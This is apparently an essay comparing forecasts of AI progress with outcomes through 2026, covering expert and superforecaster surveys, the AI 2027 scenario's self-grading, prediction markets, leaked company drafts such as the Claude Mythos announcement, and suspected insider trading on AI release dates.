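The experts scored six bits better than the superforecasters, but both groups' forecasts were much too low. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters would have given all four together a chance of about 1 in 32,000, and the experts about 1 in 500. The outcomes weren't independent, but the chance of all four can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so the superforecasters gave the combination at most a 2.3 percent chance.

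The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't generally reluctant to expect technical progress. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01 million.

Overall, the superforecasters were about as accurate on the 38 questions with known answers as experts answering in their own fields. Individuals in both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a good deal, but not enough to beat the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

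The largest error in any of these exercises was about when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences gave a median estimate of about 2054, according to Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, so the median estimate was about 28 years too late. Sarma and colleagues note that wording alone can move survey answers about AI timelines by 10 to 15 years, which would explain at most about half of the error.

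OpenAI's forecast of "2028 and beyond" was much more accurate than the survey's. OpenAI had the easier task, because it made its forecast eleven months later, after it had already won an Olympiad gold medal. But a reader who relied on the survey instead of OpenAI would have been off by decades.

A few outsiders predicted it. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with doing so in July 2025, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy". Todd had given it a 7 percent chance of happening by December 2027.

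### The survey for 2025

The AI Digest's 421 forecasters did much better on benchmarks. They had come to the survey mostly through the AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X, and nearly three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared their medians with the outcomes at the end of 2025:

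| Question | Before | Median forecast | Outcome | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points |
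| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | +$14.4bn |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% | −1.4 points |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The RE-Bench figure is slightly uncertain because it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems, and a model such as Claude Opus 4.5 might have scored higher.

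The survey gives little evidence that people who expect human-level AI soon are better at forecasting AI. Respondents who expected it by 2030 forecast higher benchmark scores than the rest, but their forecasts were slightly less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Two people can also expect the same scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI cites, for example, Eli Lifland, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that human-level AI is decades away.

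A better explanation is that almost everyone in this group expected the recent trend to continue. They were forecasting one year ahead, and many had seen OpenAI's o3 results before answering. The 2022 tournament participants were forecasting further ahead, and their deadline fell before ChatGPT was released. Todd's account of his own errors supports this explanation. In early 2025 he could see that progress had sped up the year before. The faster trend continued, but he hadn't known whether it would, so he had often forecast something halfway between it and the old one.

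On Cybench, many respondents expected developers to avoid reporting high scores, because a high score on a hacking test would suggest a dangerous model and bring scrutiny. Developers reported high scores anyway, so these respondents had misjudged the companies rather than the technology. This is only one benchmark, and a company can publish a score while holding back the model. Epoch AI found another cause of error in the written explanations, where some people judged that the tasks were hard without looking at how fast scores were rising.

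The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings. The median respondent gave 60 percent to a rise in cybersecurity from low to medium, 65 percent to the same rise in model autonomy, and 30 percent to a rise from medium to high in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. All three happened. The total log score is

log₂ 0.60 + log₂ 0.65 + log₂ 0.30 = −3.10.

Someone who had answered 50 percent to every question would have scored slightly better, at −3. Respondents lost points mainly on biology and related risks, where many did not expect models to give real help to people with only basic training. OpenAI raised that rating as a precaution, so the respondents' error was partly a failure to predict how cautious the company would be.

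The largest miss was on revenue. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given $21.8 billion from the correct starting point, so the outdated figure explains about 40 percent of the error. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, which hardly anyone expected.

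### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025), which Lifland co-wrote, had forecast much faster progress. It described month by month how a fictional company automates its own research and reaches superintelligence during 2027, and included dated figures so that others could check them.

In February 2026 they graded the part about 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), they worked out how fast each measure had moved compared with the scenario. If the scenario gave a change six months and it took nine, the pace was 6/9, or 67 percent. Overall they put reality at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace:

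- They had predicted 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72. The best score was 74.5 percent, so models made 2.5 of the expected 13 points.
- OpenAI's value reached $500 billion in October 2025. In the scenario the leading company got there in June.
- OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the scenario's $18 billion.
- AI was speeding up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they now thought it had been giving less help in early 2025 than they had assumed.

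Time horizons were either on schedule or well behind, depending on which forecast is used for comparison. They grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on their published graph, which contained an error. The lower figure is the fairer test of what the public heard, because a reader in April 2025 would have seen the graph.

The authors could have given themselves a higher score by averaging the 15 individual predictions, which would have produced 75 percent, or by taking their median, which would have produced 84 percent. They rejected both methods because seven of the predictions concerned computing power, which they thought less informative than the other measures.

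*AI 2027* was never a median forecast, so a pace of 65 percent is also less of a failure than it sounds. The year 2027 was its authors' most likely year, and their medians were later. One co-author suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which should prove too fast four times out of five. The previous month, Anthropic had told the White House that it expected powerful AI by early 2027, without warning that this was a fast scenario. A developer's official forecast was therefore about as fast as an outside scenario with a reputation for being extreme, and it was worded more confidently.

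Over 2025 the authors moved their expectations later, which turned out to be the wrong direction. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI coding had advanced faster than they expected. Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so good that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write code.

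By August they had raised their estimate of the pace from 65 percent to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). The two estimates aren't directly comparable, because the later one leaves out some older predictions that had done badly, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores. By the autumn, revenue had clearly overtaken the scenario. Todd notes that *AI 2027* had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

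The biggest revision came on November 10, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with AI responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI's contribution alone made progress 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8 is about 1.74). In the scenario, AI doesn't have that large an effect until five months later. Less than three months earlier, a speed-up of that size by November had less than a 4 percent chance in even the most aggressive version of their model. They all now expect an AI that outdoes the best human research teams to arrive at some point in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

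Much of this revision depends on one estimate. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, and at 1.3 times the part due to AI would be only about 1.2. Even so, a forecast that looked a third too fast in February was no longer clearly too fast in December.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in the summer of 2025 and has surveyed it in regular waves since. The panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. Some of its forecasts were out of date within weeks.

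In the survey wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the best time horizon at 80 percent success by the end of the year. The best figure when the wave began was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic already had that model in April, so some panelists were predicting for December a capability that a company had already built.

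| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best time horizon at 80 percent success, end of 2026 | 3 to 3.5 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32 percent (Todd, higher than most panelists) | 40 percent at the end of 2025; 94 percent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | 23 percent (Todd, well above all three groups' averages) | 53 percent at the end of 2025 |
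| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4 percent | 5.7 percent |

The FrontierMath row is the most informative, because the AI Digest's respondents had forecast the same benchmark. Early in 2025, their median forecast was 40 percent by that December. Todd, who joined LEAP that August, forecast 32 percent by the end of 2026, which was still higher than most of the panel's forecasts. So most panelists forecast a lower score than the AI Digest median, despite having more recent information and a later deadline. The two surveys may have had different rules about which scores counted, but that would hardly explain why the actual score was already above the forecast a year before the deadline.

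The panel's longer-range forecasts also look slow. Experts gave even odds that AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability by 2030, superforecasters by 2028 and the public by 2037. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes. A model would reach eight hours in late October 2026 if horizons double every four months, or in February 2027 if they double every seven months. METR's measurements could be off by a factor of two, but that would shift those dates by only four or seven months, respectively, and the experts' median would still be years late.

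LEAP members also forecast when AI would beat a superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy. Superforecasters chose 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2033, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the institute announced in July 2026 that AI had probably drawn level. The forecasts were about beating the baseline, so the event they predicted had not quite happened. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the humans' scores date from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems keep improving. This is a fair point about whether AI now matches people who are forecasting today, but it doesn't affect how the panel's dates should be judged, because the question used that same 2024 baseline.

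As with any long-range forecast, though, only errors on the low side can show up this early. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the effect on Metaculus. Of the 2,018 events with known outcomes in its sample, only 35 (1.7 percent) had deadlines still in the future, yet including them visibly changed how well calibrated Metaculus seemed. LEAP's forecasts for 2028 and 2030 have the same problem. Its forecasts for the end of 2026 mostly don't, because by early December a forecast that was much too high would be nearly as obvious as one that was too low. Todd's median of $225 billion for the leading developers' revenue at the end of the year may turn out to be much too high.

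According to Todd, most forecasters also correctly expected that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

On the arrival of artificial general intelligence, the panel and the company leaders are decades apart. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that it exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the year is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters. Anthropic's date for powerful AI was early 2027. The definitions differ, but neither is obviously harder to meet. LEAP's requires a commercial system that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. Anthropic's requires Nobel-level ability, but only in most fields. If the two describe roughly the same technology, Anthropic's forecast will prove closer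 than the experts' median unless that technology arrives after about 2038.

The 2050 figure isn't very stable either. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, expectations of AI's impact by 2040 rose about twice as much for superforecasters as for experts. Superforecasters were far more sceptical of AI than experts in 2022, but the dates they gave this spring were slightly more bullish than the experts' dates. Sarma and colleagues describe an even larger jump in another survey series, where the median date for AI that beats people at every task moved 13 years earlier between surveys a year apart.

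Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated recent progress the most, and that AI experts did better. He concludes that only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, "and only a little". He suggests that whatever company leaders expected within six months would take six to 18 months. Amodei's forecast about code fits that range.

But this comparison mixes two kinds of question. The panels mostly forecast benchmark scores and revenue, while the leaders' famous misses were about code in everyday use and the replacement of whole jobs. Nearly everyone who forecast benchmark scores guessed too low, and company leaders might well have done the same. OpenAI and the researchers both gave dates for open problems in mathematics, and both dates were too late, though OpenAI's was much closer.

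### What markets price

People who bet on AI lose something when they are wrong, which ought to encourage honest forecasts. *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that researchers tested forecasts on about one million resolved questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus. Events given a p percent chance happened about p percent of the time. An earlier version of the research, *The knowability of the future*, also reports that the probabilities were already reliable early on, when forecasters had little information.

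Technology was one of the exceptions. According to Blizovsky (2026), in *מחקר מאוניברסיטת תל אביב* ("Tel Aviv University study"), the platforms gave too high a probability to technological events and military conflicts, and too low a probability to elections. This doesn't necessarily contradict the record on benchmarks, where outsiders' forecasts were too low, because the category covers all technology and the questions are different. Many ask whether a company will launch a product by a certain date, and launches get delayed. Traders can overestimate how soon a model will come out while underestimating how good it will be.

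Prediction market contracts rarely depend directly on what AI models can do. A typical AI contract on Polymarket or Kalshi pays out if a particular company has the top model on a public leaderboard at the end of the month, or if it releases a named model by a given day. If every company's next model turned out twice as good as expected, the ranking might not change, and then neither would the price of a contract on who ranks first. A contract on a release date can help check a company's stated launch plans, but it doesn't indicate what the model will be able to do.

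Manifold and Metaculus have more questions about ability, such as whether AI will reach a given benchmark score by a given date, but few people may be trading on any one of them. If $300 of orders is enough to move a price from 20 cents to 35, a single enthusiast can raise the implied probability by 15 points, and it stays there until somebody else trades. A sudden move in a thinly traded market may mean that one person is excited, or that someone inside the company knows something.

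Distant deadlines also distort prices in real-money markets. Suppose traders think there is a 1 percent chance that AI will do something by the end of next year, but the contract costs 5 cents. Betting against it costs 95 cents and returns 99 on average, a gain of about 4 percent. If a savings account pays the same, nobody has a reason to correct the price, so it stays at five times what traders think the probability is. Likewise, a contract on an almost certain event can stay at 95 cents when everyone thinks it should be at 99. Prices for next year's AI milestones can therefore stay too close to 50 cents, and change too little when news arrives, even if no trader is mistaken about the technology.

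## What leaks and practitioners' reports have predicted

People who build a model or try it before launch know more about it than any survey panel. Some of what they know gets out early through leaked files, unnamed sources, hints and bets. The best-documented case is from March 2026, when Anthropic accidentally exposed drafts of its announcement.

### The Claude Mythos drafts

On March 26, 2026, Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could search close to 3,000 unpublished files connected with its blog, because the blog software made uploads public by default and nobody had changed the setting. One file was a draft post about Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had finished training. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) quoted the draft's main claims. According to the draft, Mythos got "dramatically higher scores" in coding, academic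 reasoning and cybersecurity than Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's best public model, and was "currently far ahead of any other AI model" in hacking ability.

The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the post, identical except that one called the model Capybara, though its subtitle still said Mythos. In both, Anthropic wrote that the model was very expensive to run and that the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release.

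Anthropic had announced nothing about Mythos before that day. After Fortune asked, a spokesperson confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change". Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that the company was also privately warning senior officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely in 2026. On April 7, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) offered Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain critical software.

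The drafts were more accurate about the model than about its release. They described early access that would gradually widen, but on April 7 Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. On June 9 it released a different model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported that Anthropic blocked Fable 5's answers in risky areas of biology and hacking and mostly passed those requests to a weaker model.

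The claims about ability can be checked against Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The last row of the table comes from AISI. The other rows come from Anthropic, which took its rivals' scores from those companies' own documents or from public leaderboards.

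| Test | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Best listed rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (changes to real software) | 77.8% | 53.4% | 57.7% |
| USA Mathematical Olympiad 2026 | 97.6% | 42.3% | 95.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), without tools | 56.8% | 40.0% | 44.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 94.5% | 91.3% | 94.3% |
| CyberGym (reproducing known security flaws) | 83% | 67% | None listed |
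| Simulated attack on a company network, average steps completed | 22 of 32 | 16 of 32 | 16 or fewer |

Mythos scored dramatically higher than Opus 4.6 on every test except GPQA Diamond, where there was little room left to improve. The drafts did not compare Mythos with rivals on academic reasoning, where its lead was often small. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, for example, was 2.4 points behind on the Olympiad. On the published tests where Mythos was ahead, its median lead over the best listed rival was 13.1 points, according to R&D World's *Mythos leads 17 of 18 published comparisons* (2026).

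Tests in early April supported the boldest claim, which was about hacking. Mythos was the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack, which AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. It also completed 73 percent of expert-level hacking tasks, and no model could do any of these before April 2025. However, no one was defending the simulated network, and Mythos could not finish a second simulation, of an industrial plant.

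On one test, the company-network attack, a rival model matched Mythos within weeks. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos that AISI tested. Anthropic's estimate in May was that rivals would need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos, but OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 by then. A newer version of Mythos did better, finishing the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and it also finished the industrial simulation.

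Anthropic wrote the leaked Mythos drafts as official statements it had not yet published, so the case is not evidence that leakers are more accurate than official statements. The drafts are useful because they show what the company was prepared to claim before publication. If Anthropic habitually toned down its claims for the public, the published version should have been milder than the drafts, but it wasn't. In April the company described "a striking leap" and wrote that AI could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

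The leak did reveal a delay between internal use and announcement. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since February 24, 30 days before the leak and 42 days before the announcement. Anyone who judged the state of AI in mid-March by released models was judging it by Opus 4.6.

### Q* and o1

On November 22, 2023, five days after OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, Reuters' *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the board about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity. The project, called Q*, could reportedly solve mathematics problems at the level of a grade-school student. Reuters relied on two unnamed sources and had not been able to see the letter. The Verge then quoted a source who said that the board had never received one.

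The day before the board fired him, Altman told a conference that he had recently been in the room for a major advance, but did not say what it was. After he returned, he called the report about Q* an "unfortunate leak" and would not discuss it.

In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had a new name, Strawberry, and was about reasoning. OpenAI released o1-preview that September, almost ten months after the first story. The company had used reinforcement learning to train the model to work through a problem at length before answering. On a qualifying exam for the Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved 83 percent of the problems, while GPT-4o solved 13 percent.

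A reader who took the leak seriously would have expected a new method to bring large gains in mathematics, more than anyone could have learned from Altman's public remarks. But Reuters' sources gave no date or score. The claimed threat to humanity can't be scored as a forecast at all, and grade-school mathematics was a strange basis for it unless the researchers were thinking about where the method would lead.

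### Reports that progress was slowing

The next two leaks, by contrast, suggested that progress was slowing. In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some of the company's researchers thought it was not reliably better at certain tasks, including coding. Bloomberg reported within days that Google and Anthropic were having similar trouble, while Altman posted, "there is no wall."

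The Information's sources were right about Orion. OpenAI released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and Altman warned that it would not "crush benchmarks". In the scores Kaplan published, it is modestly ahead of GPT-4o and behind o1, which OpenAI had finished earlier. But many readers of The Information's report had concluded that AI as a whole was stalling, and Altman was right that it was not. Within six weeks of the report, OpenAI announced o3, which made a large gain on FrontierMath. The sources had tested one model built with one training method, and the fast progress was coming from a different method.

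On August 1, 2025, while Altman was promoting GPT-5, The Information reported that the model's gains would not compare with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Two early testers told Reuters much the same a few days later. The Information and the testers predicted the public's reaction better than OpenAI did. They were also right, though barely, on METR's time horizon, which doubled 4.6 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5 and 5.2 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

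### Leaks that promised too much

In March 2023 the startup founder Siqi Chen posted that he had been told GPT-5 would finish training that December, and that OpenAI expected it to reach artificial general intelligence. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, 20 months after the date Chen was given for the end of training, and it was not artificial general intelligence.

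Axios, a more respectable source, made a similar mistake in January 2025. It reported that a leading company, possibly OpenAI, would announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents" within weeks, and that OpenAI staff were telling friends they were excited and spooked by recent progress. The next day, Altman told his followers to cut their expectations "100x". OpenAI then released Operator, which used a web browser on a user's behalf, and deep research, which wrote long reports from online sources. The model behind Operator completed 38 percent of the tasks in the OSWorld benchmark, compared with about 72 percent for people. Deep research was useful, but "super-agent" overstated what either product could do.

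Leaked release dates can also turn out to be wrong. In October 2024 The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. Altman called the story "fake news", and the model came out in February 2025. The Verge may still have described the plan correctly, since a company can change its schedule, sometimes in response to a leak.

| Leak | Claim | Company's public position | Release | Closer to the outcome |
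|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-5 finishes training that year and is general intelligence | Not training GPT-5 | GPT-5, August 2025 | Company |
| November 2023 | Q* is a breakthrough in mathematics | An unspecified recent advance | o1-preview, September 2024 | Leak |
| November 2024 | Orion is a modest gain | "There is no wall" | GPT-4.5, February 2025 | Leak on the model, company on the field |
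| January 2025 | PhD-level agents within weeks | Expect far less | Operator and deep research, January and February 2025 | Company |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 is a smaller leap than GPT-4 | A large leap | GPT-5, August 2025 | Leak |
| March 2026 | Mythos is far ahead in hacking | No announcement, then "a step change" | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | The same source |

These six leaks don't support the view that companies publicly understate what insiders expect. Four of them pointed to more capability than the companies were acknowledging, but two of those four were wrong, and one of the other two was Anthropic's own text. The leaks about Orion and GPT-5, which lowered expectations, were right about the models.

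### Anonymous models and staff hints

Practitioners sometimes get to try a model before they know what it is. On Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. In late April 2024 a model called "gpt2-chatbot" appeared there, and impressed users guessed that it was GPT-4.5 or GPT-5. Altman encouraged them by posting that he had "a soft spot" for GPT-2. Two more versions followed in May. On May 13 OpenAI released GPT-4o, which one of its researchers identified as one of these models.

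The users had correctly worked out who made the model and that a launch was near. They expected too much of it, though. The site turns votes into ratings, and a model that leads another by d points should win a share of votes equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

GPT-4o led its predecessor by roughly 60 points, according to OpenAI, so voters preferred it about 59 percent of the time. That is a real improvement, but well short of what people expected when they guessed the model was GPT-5.

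A test version may also differ from the model that the company releases. In April 2025 Meta advertised second place on the site for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked 32nd. Researchers found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants beforehand. Choosing the best score from that many variants is likely to give an inflated result even without tuning. If 27 equally good variants each get a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest-rated will appear about 20 points better than it is.

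### Forecasts from published numbers

Some practitioners had no inside information about Mythos and forecast its abilities anyway. Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*, estimated its time horizon on the day Anthropic announced it. He compared earlier models' combined benchmark scores with their METR results, found a close fit for 14 reasoning models, and arrived at 16 hours. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Over eight months of progress in two*, used a jump in Anthropic's own capability index. Its calculation was that Mythos stood 2.86 doublings above the 12 hours of Opus 4.6:

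12 × 2^2.86 ≈ 87 hours.

In May, METR published a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, The Decoder reported in *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. Donahue's estimate was very close, while the other forecast, 87 hours, was outside the interval. But only five of METR's 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer, and METR had tested an early version of the model, so the higher estimate may have been less wrong than it looks. Both forecasts started from largely public scores, but they differed by a factor of five because one was based on the old relation between scores and horizons continuing to hold and the other was based on the size of the latest jump.

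The longest record of predictions by practitioners is in the State of AI Report (2026), an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich and his firm, Air Street Capital. Each edition since 2018 has ended with predictions for the next twelve months, which Benaich and his firm grade in the following edition. Of 69 graded predictions, they count 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The success rate is 48 percent if the partly right predictions count for nothing, 57 percent if they count for half, and 67 percent if they count in full.

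How partial hits are counted matters more for the latest batch. Of ten predictions from 2025, two were hits, five were partial hits and three were misses, so the hit rate ranges from 20 percent if partial hits count as misses to 70 percent if they count as hits.

In an analysis of its predictions up to 2024, which gave half credit for partial hits, the State of AI Report scored 75 percent on what companies would build and sell, 63 percent on research, and 38 percent on investment and geopolitics. The report attributes most of its misses to timing. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. It marked that prediction as a miss, though it later came true. Amodei's defenders also say that his forecast about code was only early, but the State of AI Report counts its own early forecasts as wrong.

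Fixing the wording in advance makes this a much better record than any leaker has. It still can't show whether the forecasters were overconfident, because they don't attach probabilities to their predictions. Getting 48 percent right would be almost perfect calibration if they gave each prediction an even chance, but poor calibration if they were 80 percent sure. They also grade themselves, and as investors they may gain when people expect AI companies to do well.

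### Insiders on prediction markets

Trading can reveal private knowledge even if nobody discloses it. Suppose a contract that pays a dollar if OpenAI launches a model by Saturday costs 30 cents, and an employee knows the launch is on Thursday. The employee will make 70 cents on each contract bought at that price. The purchases also push up the price, so anyone watching can tell that somebody has become more confident of a launch, but not who or why.

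OpenAI has fired an employee over prediction-market trades, according to a Wired report summarized in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. A spokesperson said company policy forbids using confidential information for personal gain, "including in prediction markets". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

Polymarket records trades on a public ledger under account addresses instead of names, so outsiders can look for patterns. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, used account age, trading history and bet size to flag 77 positions in 60 accounts as suspicious, dating back to March 2023. Many were bets on when OpenAI would release products such as Sora, its video generator, and GPT-5.

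Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* describes 13 accounts that were opened in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT web browser in 2025 and together bet $309,486 on the launch date. Drew's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* reports that four accounts made more than $13,000 between them in December 2025 by betting that OpenAI would release a model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11.

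Google has had a suspected case too. Card Player reported that an account called AlphaRacoon made more than $1 million in a day by winning 22 of 23 bets about Google searches. A software engineer who drew attention to the account said it had earlier made over $150,000 betting on the release of Gemini 3.0. Some people on social media alleged that its owner worked at Google.

How unlikely this streak is depends on the prices of the bets. Luck would produce at least 22 wins in 23 bets about three times in a million if every bet was at even money, and about two times in three if every bet was on a 95 percent favorite. But making $1 million on contracts that cost 95 cents would take a stake of about $19 million, and the engineer put the account's open positions at $3.9 million. At least some of the winning bets must therefore have been on outcomes that other traders thought much less likely than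 95 percent.

Informed traders can make a prediction market's prices more accurate, and Gizmodo notes that the markets at first seemed to welcome them. But they complicate comparisons between developers and outsiders. A price from the last two days before a launch may partly reflect what the developer's own staff know, so a fair comparison should use prices from weeks earlier. The AI bets in these cases were also about release dates, and nobody has documented an insider betting on how well a model would score.

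### The leaks people remember

People retell the story of Q* because o1 followed, and they have mostly forgotten the rumors that came to nothing. This selection can give someone with no information an impressive record. If 200 anonymous accounts each make five yes-or-no guesses about upcoming launches, and each guess has an even chance of being right, about six accounts will get all five right. Those accounts will gain followers while the rest lose them. An account can also improve its apparent record by deleting its misses.

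Most leaks concern names and dates. "Orion", "Strawberry" and "Capybara" were all genuine, but anyone who overhears a code name can repeat it without having seen what the model can do. A genuine name also makes the claims that accompany it seem more credible. The Decoder's article on Mythos mentioned an OpenAI model code-named "Spud", which Altman had reportedly told staff could "really accelerate the economy". No test result could disprove that claim, even if the name was right.

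To test leakers fairly, someone would have to record every claim from a chosen set of sources on the day it appeared, including implausible ones. Each claim would need a deadline and a result that would prove it false. The record should also include the company's statements and a forecasting platform's estimates from that day, since a leaker who repeats the consensus adds no information. Several outlets quoting the same insider should count once, and leaked company documents should count as the company's own forecasts.

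The test would need a fair number of claims, too. Suppose a leaker gives 80 percent to things that happen 80 percent of the time, and a platform gives them 60 percent. The leaker's average advantage per claim is

0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.13 bits.

On average, it would take about 33 independent claims to reach odds of 20 to one that the leaker knew more than the platform. The six leaks in the table would be far too few even if there were no problem with how people came to remember them.

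## Forecasts from inside and outside the companies for 2026, compared

Developers' and outsiders' forecasts can be compared fairly only if they predict the same thing and were made at about the same time, which was seldom true for 2026. Developers published almost no numbers for the year, but two outsiders published many. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published hers on January 14 in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research published his in the autumn of 2025. He also worked out what would have to happen during 2026 if Anthropic was right to expect powerful AI by early 2027.

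| Subject | Outsiders | Nearest developer statement | Outcome by early December 2026 | How well the questions match | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI completes half the time | 16 hours (Greenblatt), 24 hours (Cotra) | Tasks of days or weeks, "soon" (OpenAI) | About 40 hours | Poorly; OpenAI gave no date or success rate | OpenAI, on a loose reading |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 169 (Cotra) | None | 174 | No match | Nobody to compare |
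| Planning a wedding for 100 guests | 20 percent (Cotra) | Follows from powerful AI by early 2027 (Anthropic) | Not by August | Fairly well, though Anthropic has a few more months | Cotra |
| Original mathematics | 20 percent for a top-journal paper (Cotra) | "Very small discoveries" (OpenAI) | Several famous problems solved | Poorly; one is a probability, the other a size | Unclear; both too low |
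| Speed of research engineers | 1.75 times normal by December (Greenblatt) | 5 times by September, on Greenblatt's reading of Anthropic | Evidence conflicts | Well, but Anthropic never gave the figure | Greenblatt on tasks, Anthropic on overall pace |
| Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39 percent of US adults expect it | 91 percent of Anthropic staff expect it | Open | Well | Too early |

### Long software tasks

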